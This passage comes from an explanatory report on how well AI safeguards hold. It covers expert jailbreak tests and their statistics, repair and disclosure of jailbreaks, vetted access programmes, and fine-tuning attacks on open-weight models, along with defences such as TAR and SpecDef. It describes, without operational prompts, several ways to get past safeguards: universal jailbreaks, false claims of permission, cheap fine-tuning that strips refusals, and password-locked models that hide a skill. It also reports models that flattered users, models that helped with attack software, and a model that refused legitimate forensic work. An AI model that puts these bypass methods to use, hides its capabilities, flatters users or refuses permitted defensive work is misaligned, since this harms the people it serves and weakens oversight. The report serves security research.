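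AISI's experts could do that, and they had help that no ordinary attacker would get. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. OpenAI says that in tests of its biology safeguards, AISI also received unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and could have individual safeguards switched off to test the others separately.

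AISI could see which check was triggered and why, while an outsider attacking GPT-5.6 mostly learns only whether an answer came back. A combination lock shows why such information can save so much time. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them in turn needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 40 attempts would always be enough. The saving for AI safeguards might be much smaller or larger, but AISI's hours probably underestimate the time an equally skilled outsider would need.

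The two teams also attacked different versions of the system. AISI ran its rounds while OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards. FAR.AI's results date from the week of July 13, a few days after the release. By then, OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. Four private companies had also been attacking the safeguards since early June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

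No published test varies these factors one at a time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The Astra result suggests that inside information isn't enough by itself, because the companies that tested Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them and still found nothing that met the criteria.

### Reading "none found"

If n attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and share the same chance of success, p. The largest p that would still leave a 5 percent chance of n failures in a row is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is approximately

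p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates, the limit is 0.3 percent. The toolkit's components can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000. The random test therefore can't distinguish a model with no universal jailbreak in that pool from one with a couple of hundred thousand. The 500 expert-built candidates give a looser limit of 0.6 percent, but it applies to attacks that a capable person would choose.

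FAR.AI's own estimate of over $14,000 uses the same rule. Its cost formula divides by the number of successes, which is impossible when there are none, so the researchers put in about three instead. With 1,000 candidates, that gives one success per 333 tries:

estimated cost = (1,000 ÷ 3) × cost per candidate ≈ $14,200.

Each candidate therefore costs about $43. Timm and colleagues conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

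That wording is slightly too strong. If one candidate in 333 worked, attackers would spend $14,200 on average, but half would succeed for under $10,000, and about a quarter would succeed within the first 100 candidates, for around $4,300. But the true success rate could be far below the one-in-333 limit, or zero, and then the cost would be much higher.

FAR.AI also reports the same $14,200 estimate for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This estimate depends mainly on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many candidates and still found nothing, the estimate would have risen to about $142,000 without any change in the model's safeguards.

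The attempts weren't independent either, because the candidates share components. If 1,000 overlapping candidates were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the limit would rise from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. FAR.AI corrects for this kind of overlap by comparing the candidates that succeeded, which can't be done when none did. Even a perfect calculation would apply only to the toolkit's own attacks, so AISI's success against GPT-5.6 with a different set of attacks doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result.

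In its account of the private companies' tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts they made or how many hours they spent. It is encouraging that four experienced teams found nothing, but without those numbers the result can't be used to set an upper limit on the success rate.

In 2025, about 3,700 hours of human testing produced one full success against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. One success is too few to estimate precisely how long the classifiers hold. If successes arrive at random, the result is consistent with anything from one success per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. The 3,700 hours are also a combined total. If 370 people each spent ten hours and one of them succeeded, that person would have needed only ten hours. The result therefore doesn't show that these classifiers were 500 times stronger than the safeguards AISI broke in seven hours. In 2026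 a team that included AISI's Xander Davies reported an automated attack that also succeeded against the classifiers.

A cost of $14,000 would deter most people acting alone, but well-resourced attackers could easily afford it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its strongest safeguards, could significantly help such attackers. Even at an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 would have cost about 50 times FAR.AI's estimate.

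### What the trend supports

The 40-fold increase in hold time that AISI found over six months didn't carry over to its 2026 tests. Its published figures for that year are six hours of expert attack for GPT-5.5 and often a matter of hours for GPT-5.6. If hold time had kept growing 40-fold every six months, the next generation of models would have withstood about 280 hours, and the one after that about 11,000.

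Safeguards may still have improved despite these results. The earlier two results were for biology and the later ones were for computer security, which is harder to screen. AISI may also have had more inside information in the later tests. And testers get better with practice. OpenAI says its private red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. If attackers improve as fast as safeguards, an attack takes the same number of hours even though the safeguards are stronger.

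Comparisons by one tester using one method would be more informative, but they are scarce. When FAR.AI tested two versions of Grok, Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks that experts had found on Grok 4.3, but it had a similar number or more in each of the other four domains. This looks like work on biology rather than general progress. The test could not show improvement for Anthropic or OpenAI because their previous models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) had already scored zero. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests show progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but they leave out the classifiers.

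The evidence is strongest for the modest claim that the best-defended hosted models can no longer be broken with the public methods that once worked for an expert in ten minutes. This took sustained work. FAR.AI dates the start of the current layered defences to May 2025 at Anthropic and July 2025 at OpenAI, more than a year before its tests. It also found that two other leading developers had not caught up, although the necessary defences were publicly known.

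There is much less evidence that any hosted safeguard can withstand skilled attackers for months. It consists mainly of developers' reports that testing before launch found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. A better test would have one team attack each new model with ordinary access, for a fixed number of hours and with the same definition of success, and publish the result whether or not the attack succeeded.

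A jailbreak that takes six hours to find becomes more useful to an attacker as models improve. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 failed to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, had both solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted way in.

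## Repairing a broken safeguard and vetting who gets access

A hosted model whose safeguards an expert can break in six hours may still be fairly well protected if its developer fixes each break quickly. Satellite broadcasters had to mail new cards to their customers, but the host of an AI model can update every user at once by changing the system on its own servers. The host can also decide who gets access to the model's full capabilities.

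### The share of time a safeguard is open

After someone finds a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, block it (often by retraining a classifier) and run it again to check that the block works. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also re-ran the jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing, since a new model can be vulnerable to jailbreaks that were already blocked.

Suppose a safeguard holds for T days on average before someone breaks it, and each break then stays open for R days. Over many such cycles, the share of time the safeguard is open is

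R ÷ (T + R).

If a safeguard holds for 60 days (T) and then stays broken for 12 days until it is repaired (R), it is open for 12 days in every 72, or one sixth of the time. Engineers use the same formula, R/(T + R), to calculate machine downtime.

R begins when an attacker first has a working jailbreak, which may be long before the developer learns of it. In the top row of this table, ten of the twelve days pass before anyone at the company notices the jailbreak.

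| Days until a break | Days to notice | Days to fix | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2 | 16.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 15.5% |
| 60 | 5 | 2 | 10.4% |
| 120 | 10 | 2 | 9.1% |

Doubling the speed at which engineers fix jailbreaks hardly helps. Even if they fixed every jailbreak instantly, the safeguard would still be broken 14 percent of the time. Halving the time it takes to notice a break helps nearly as much as making the safeguard last twice as long.

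The formula assumes the safeguard has one weak point at a time. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, which suggests that several can exist at once. If there were four independent weak points, each exploitable a sixth of the time, at least one would be exploitable about 52 percent of the time (1 − (5/6)⁴). An attacker who finds the safeguard intact may also be willing to wait for the next break, which takes 60 days on average if breaks come at random. But an unpublished jailbreak helps only the people who know about it, so the formula overstates the danger from most potential attackers.

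A developer needs records of how its model was used to notice that a safeguard has been broken. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, but said this carried "real costs" with those customers and has since loosened the policy. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the model's successor, business customers will be able to keep the records in cloud storage they control, and by default they will do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Anthropic says the new system will still be state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. But the company will have fewer records to search if it learns of a jailbreak weeks after its first use, and how quickly a jailbreak is noticed will depend partly on how carefully customers review their own records.

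### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a repair under pressure. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the model down, without giving details of the threat. The export-control order barring access by foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

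Anthropic's vetted partners lost Mythos 5 too, although the reported problem was with the public version's safeguards.

The government treated the jailbreak as dangerous. Axios's sources said Amazon's researchers had reached capabilities in the model that threatened national security. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, cites a public post by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

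In Anthropic's view, the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. On the website of her company, Luta Security, she called on the government to lift the controls and restore defenders' access. About 100 security professionals made the same demand in an open letter, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

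The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak exposed. The company named the models it had tested, and the officials quoted in these accounts named no ability that weaker models lacked. Its supporters weren't neutral, since Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and many of the letter's signatories use such models in their work. But the government also complained that Anthropic had been overconfident, and the later tests don't resolve that complaint. Nobody could be sure on Friday afternoon how far the method went, and Anthropic's insistence that the jailbreak was narrow couldn't settle the question, because a company that had misjudged a serious jailbreak would have said the same.

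Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government's approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

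The model had been on sale for a little over three days and off for more than 18. R was short, at most those three days, because nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was off. But the repair left customers without the model during the shutdown, and after July 1 they still had to deal with the new classifier's extra false alarms. Moussouris had predicted something like this, arguing that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defenders.

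In September Anthropic lifted much of the restriction. Its Fable 5.1 model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to write exploits for them. About three months after the shutdown, the public could ask directly for most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for jailbreak severity. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions.

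| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the scores are roughly logarithmic, adding them amounts to multiplying the quantities they stand for. That fits the rule that a jailbreak with no capability gain rates zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Assessors may not lower the final level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak revealed one critical flaw in widely used software.

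If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0. But the scale may not have settled the argument in June, because scoring capability gain requires finding out what other models can do. Officials wanted a decision in 90 minutes, while Anthropic had a partial answer the same evening and published its full comparison 18 days later. The scale would help more if the government and the developers agreed in advance on which models to compare and who would run the tests.

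Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

Outsiders can help developers learn of a broken safeguard sooner if they have somewhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that they mostly have nowhere to do so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

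OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks on weapons topics, but only from accepted researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. The companies also grade the reports themselves, against criteria the researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer that advertises its models' resistance to attack has a reason to give low grades.

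Anthropic's newer channel for computer-security jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure Anthropic came under in June. They would like Anthropic to open a similar channel for weapons topics, where a jailbreak could do at least as much harm.

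Google doesn't think jailbreaks belong in a disclosure programme. It says fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines, and it relies on reporting buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but couldn't describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute that fixes must take long-term work, because some techniques let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

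Secrecy is useful before a jailbreak is fixed, because attackers could use a published one in the meantime. Software security handles this with an embargo of a few months, after which the finder may publish. An embargo works less well for jailbreaks, because one that has been fixed on one company's model may still work on a rival's, or on an open-weight model that nobody can repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal mostly solves this problem. Prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.

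A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each fix took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's process, but developers don't have to take part. Without published repair times, nobody outside the companies can calculate R ÷ (T + R) from real data.

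### A claim of permission costs nothing

Repairing a safeguard deals with methods of bypassing it. Some attackers don't need such a method, because they ask for something a professional might legitimately want and say they are allowed to have it.

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed prompt logs from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini that criminals had accidentally left exposed. Across models and platforms, users could often get help just by claiming to own the target or to have permission. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Some models asked for proof of authorization and some refused outright, but they were inconsistent. In one case, the model objected only after it had supplied working attack software. In another, the model refused, so the user switched to one without safeguards, which did the work.

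Talos doesn't say how often such claims failed. It could study only criminals careless enough to leave their logs behind, and better-hidden attackers may use different methods. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels relied mostly on closed models, whose weights aren't public. Novices got programs that barely worked, while experts built highly effective ones.

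A little probability shows why the claim is worth so little. After any test, the odds that a user is honest are

new odds = old odds × (share of honest users who pass ÷ share of criminals who pass).

Suppose nine in ten people who ask for exploit code are honest and the rest are criminals. Anyone can type a sentence claiming permission, so if that were the only requirement, both groups would pass equally often and the odds that an admitted person is honest would stay at 9 to 1. Now suppose a check of identity documents and employment passes 95 percent of honest applicants and 2 percent of criminals. Out of 10,000 applicants, the check would admit 8,550 honest people and 20 criminals, raising the odds to about 430 to 1, but it would also turn away 450 honest people.

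These rates are invented, but the ratio can only be high if the test is hard for a criminal to pass. A model gains little by asking for a contract in the conversation. The user can forge one and the model can't contact anyone to verify it, so the check has to take place outside the conversation.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic chose the users one by one when it began Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to companies including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase for defensive work, according to Fortune (2026). CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* reports that for the June expansion, Anthropic picked organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

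Anthropic is moving to a system in which users apply for access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1. It has one programme for computer security and another, developed with the US government, for the life sciences. A biologist admitted to the life sciences programme gets looser biology safeguards, while all other safeguards stay in place.

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers, which are described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removed the checks around GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work. OpenAI measured how often the models in each tier would complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits.

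| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The lower tier made almost no difference for these requests, because the model's own refusal training still applied after the outside checks were gone. OpenAI therefore trained a separate version that refuses less. The company has been more cautious with its strongest general models. GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only Red loosens them.

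According to OpenAI's help page, an individual who wants Daybreak needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key whose login secret cannot be copied. Organisations go through a separate process. Applicants also describe the defensive work they plan to do, and OpenAI reviews each request before granting access. Because an identity check cannot show what someone will do, OpenAI also requires legal declarations and monitors use.

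OpenAI puts stricter limits on accounts it judges to be higher risk, but these limits work only if new accounts are hard to get. Anthropic says that people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. A fake account starts with ordinary access, so a banned or restricted user can use one to start over. But it doesn't get special access through Daybreak or Glasswing until somebody approves it.

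### How vetting fails

Glasswing's first known failure came on the day Anthropic announced it. A small group of unauthorised users, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, reached Mythos Preview through that contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most closely held model, and its own safeguards played no part in the breach. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. T was therefore less than a day, and R was probably at least two weeks.

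The risk from insiders grows with the number of people admitted. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the access or passing it on. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 5 percent with 500 people and about 86 percent with 20,000. The same calculation applies to leaked films, but the consequences are milder here because a host can revoke access once it notices the leak.

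Thieves can also take over an honest customer's account. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic warned users that criminals were stealing logged-in Claude sessions with general-purpose malware. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) records that Anthropic revoked access, removed payment methods and refunded the victims. The thieves were using up other people's paid allowances, and neither source mentions vetted access. But whoever steals a vetted defender's session presumably gets that defender's permissions too. A security key protects the login, which these thieves bypassed. The key does make it harder to lend an account to someone far away, though it can't stop colleagues from sharing a computer.

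Vetting also shuts out people it should admit. CX Today reports that British banks were still pressing for Mythos access in June. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at launch, and Daybreak isn't offered in every region. OpenAI also removed some verified users through a technical error, then apologised and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes losing access a day after receiving it.

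Delays in granting access do the most harm during an attack. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data, according to Cisco Talos, which calls this the "safety penalty". A review that takes even a few days is too slow for a company under attack, so defenders need approval beforehand.

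## Safeguards on models whose weights are public

A developer can fix jailbreaks and vet users when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when people run their own copies of a model whose weights are public. The only safeguards that come with a copy are those trained into the weights, and anyone who has the copy can change the weights.

### What a developer gives up on release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall.

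*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that many people use open-weight models on a cloud provider's servers, and that the provider is often the developer. The provider can add classifiers and ban users, so a casual user may face much the same protections as on a closed model. Anyone who wants to avoid them can download the weights and run the model without the classifiers.

The share of time a safeguard is open is R ÷ (T + R), where T is how long it holds and R is how long it then stays open. When a model's weights are public, R lasts as long as anyone keeps using the old copies. If the safeguard holds for one day and the model stays useful for two years, the safeguard is open for more than 99.8 percent of that time.

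Legal restrictions offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer needs a different margin of safety for open weights, and should assess it before release by considering what the model enables, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope.

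Someone who steals a hosted model's weights has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model. In some ways theft is worse than release. Before publishing a model, a developer can test what altered copies would do and withhold the model if the results are bad. If it plans to host the model instead, it may accept more dangerous capabilities because it relies on classifiers and account checks, which a thief escapes. The thief might even find a version that already lacks safeguards, like the one OpenAI supplied to SecureBio.

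Someone who steals a model's weights has good reason not to share them, since publishing them would help rivals and expose the theft. The stolen model might then serve only one government or criminal group that could afford the hardware to run it, instead of everyone. The developer might not know about the theft, and so couldn't warn anyone. All of this is inference, as there is almost no public record of such thefts.

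A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. Forkast reports that on July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of secretly doing this to Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau was investigating. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model five days after the accusation. If Kratsios is right, some of the abilities that Anthropic's safeguards restrict may now be available without those safeguards.

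### Removing refusals for less than $200

In 2023 several teams showed that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing, and a third team needed about 100 examples, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Qi's team also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals, so a customer might remove them by accident. This is consistent with Qi's later finding that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer.

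The cheapest of these results was on a hosted model whose developer sold fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore argues that restricting open weights does not fix the more basic weakness. That is a fair criticism of the view that hosting is enough by itself, but a host can inspect the training data, keep its classifiers running on the altered model and withdraw the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* replies that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that it is irreversible. The two prices above don't support the claim about cost, and irreversibility is the stronger point.

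Developers have improved refusal training a great deal since 2023, but there is little sign that it has become harder to remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*, including five with added protection against tampering. For each model, they searched for the most harmful altered version that kept at least 90 percent of the original's score on a general-knowledge test. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Tampering pushed every model above 0.74 on this scale, and the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

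The condition on general knowledge makes these scores more meaningful. Without it, one altered version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, even though its general-knowledge score had dropped from 59 to 18 percent and its advice would probably have been poor. Larger models were no better at keeping their refusals. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

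None of those 21 models dates from 2026, and the evidence on newer ones is thinner. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report, quotes the developer of a tool for removing refusals, who claimed to have stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The developer has an interest in saying so, but the reporters used the same tool on an older Meta model in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Forkast cited only earlier research for the claim that a little fine-tuning would remove Kimi K3's refusals. That claim is probably right, since no published result suggests that the models of 2026 are more resistant.

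Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. The tool's author says that by May 2026 users had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The download count overstates the number of people, many of whom presumably wanted nothing dangerous. How much the missing refusals matter also depends on what information the model can provide. One answer the reporters obtained was the lethal dose of a toxin, which toxicology references also give.

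### A skill behind a password

If ten examples can bring out forbidden answers, the examples probably didn't teach the model much. Researchers can test this idea more cleanly by hiding a skill themselves, so that they know exactly what is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They used answers from a weak model and a strong one, and paired each problem x with both:

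x → the weak model's answer

password + x + password → the strong model's answer

In 80 percent of the cases with weak answers, the researchers added a wrong password, such as "My car is in the shop," so that the model had to learn the particular password instead of responding to any added sentence. The finished model looked as weak as the one it imitated to anyone who didn't know the password.

Fine-tuning a password-locked model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full skill without the password. It could also restore other locked skills, even some locked with different passwords. A few examples can't teach a difficult skill from nothing, so they must have led the model to use what it already had.

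The amount of training a model needs before it shows a capability is therefore a rough test of whether the capability was hidden or absent, and researchers apply the same test to unlearned models. A model that lacks a skill but has several related ones may also learn it quickly, which limits the test's accuracy. The password experiment used ordinary fine-tuning to build its lock, and a lock designed to survive fine-tuning might keep a capability hidden through more training.

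### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. It exposes the model to hostile fine-tuning during training, rather than to the hostile prompts used in the adversarial training described earlier. The best-known version is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

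They began with an ordinary safeguard that suppressed hazardous knowledge. Then they ran 750 rounds of training. In each round they simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights, and measured how much of the knowledge came back. They then changed the original weights so that such attacks would recover less. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

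The first term measures how well the attacks work, and the second measures the damage to the model's other abilities. For biosecurity, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1.

How well the safeguard works depends heavily on how L_tamper defines a failed attack. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error large, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of that training, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding the model for keeping its probability spread widely over the possible next tokens throughout the attack.

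Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished TAR model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps each. On multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity, where guessing scores 25 percent, the model averaged 35.2 percent after the attacks, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended model. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over three versions of the method. A version meant to protect refusals was less effective. After fine-tuning, 63.9 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some attacks unlike those in its training.

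That last admission matters more than the average does. If 25 attacks left the model at 33.8 percent and one restored it completely to 70.5 percent, the average would still be 35.2 percent, and an attacker would need only the one that worked. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, define resistance as the number of training steps needed to make a model serve a harmful purpose without degrading its original performance. Since the attacker chooses the method, the relevant figure is the smallest:

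resistance = minimum over attacks of (steps to reach harmful score s with other abilities intact).

Later tests were much less favourable to TAR.

| Test | Measure | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Biosecurity score after attack, average | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, TAR's published model | Harmfulness after the worst attack (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
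| Hossain and colleagues, their own version | Harmfulness after attack, average | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rosati and colleagues, four of five training settings | Steps to score 60% on biosecurity | 10–30 | 66–126 |
| Rosati and colleagues, the fifth setting | Same | 93 | Not reached in 510 |

A developer could truthfully report that TAR resisted the attack for 510 steps at one setting, but by the formal measure it resisted for about 66. At the four settings where TAR failed, the attacker needed three to seven times as many steps as with an unprotected model. That is a real improvement, but it adds perhaps a few minutes of computing.

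TAR also turned out to reduce the model's general ability more than first thought. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model answered 18 percent of a difficult general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that gap came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The model is less useful to attackers partly because of this general loss of ability, which affects all users.

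Hossain and colleagues applied TAR and six other methods to three models, and none of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Under those conditions, Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack still raised the score of every model protected by the two methods in this comparison to at least 0.82.

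This gap between developers' and outsiders' results is common. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing a defence often claim it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, while independent tests find that the best methods withstand several hundred steps. Even for filtered models, the choice of settings can change the result. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that a filtered model withstood 10,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues brought one to their 60 percent mark in about 126 steps at one setting.

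### Making fine-tuning slow

Rosati and colleagues then tried to slow down fine-tuning for any purpose. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the model's error. If the error changes very sharply as the weights change, only tiny steps are safe. A number L measures this sharpness. Even for the best method of this kind, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of L, so multiplying L by 10,000 means about 100 times as many steps.

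SpecDef raises L without changing what the model does. It multiplies some of the numbers that control how strongly a layer amplifies its input, then adds another layer that cancels the change. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Replacing these numbers with 0.0002 and 30,000 gives the same result, 6 times the input. But adding 0.001 to the first number raises the result by 0.003 times the input in the original model and by 30 times the input in the changed one. A training step that was harmless before now wrecks the model, and a much smaller step may be lost when the computer rounds the numbers.

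Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it changed scores on ordinary tests by about one point at most. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain the Llama model on biosecurity material ruined it, usually within about ten steps. The researchers count this as a success for the defence because a ruined model is no use to anyone. In tests with harmful requests, some attempts still worked at 10,000, and only a multiplier of one million stopped them all.

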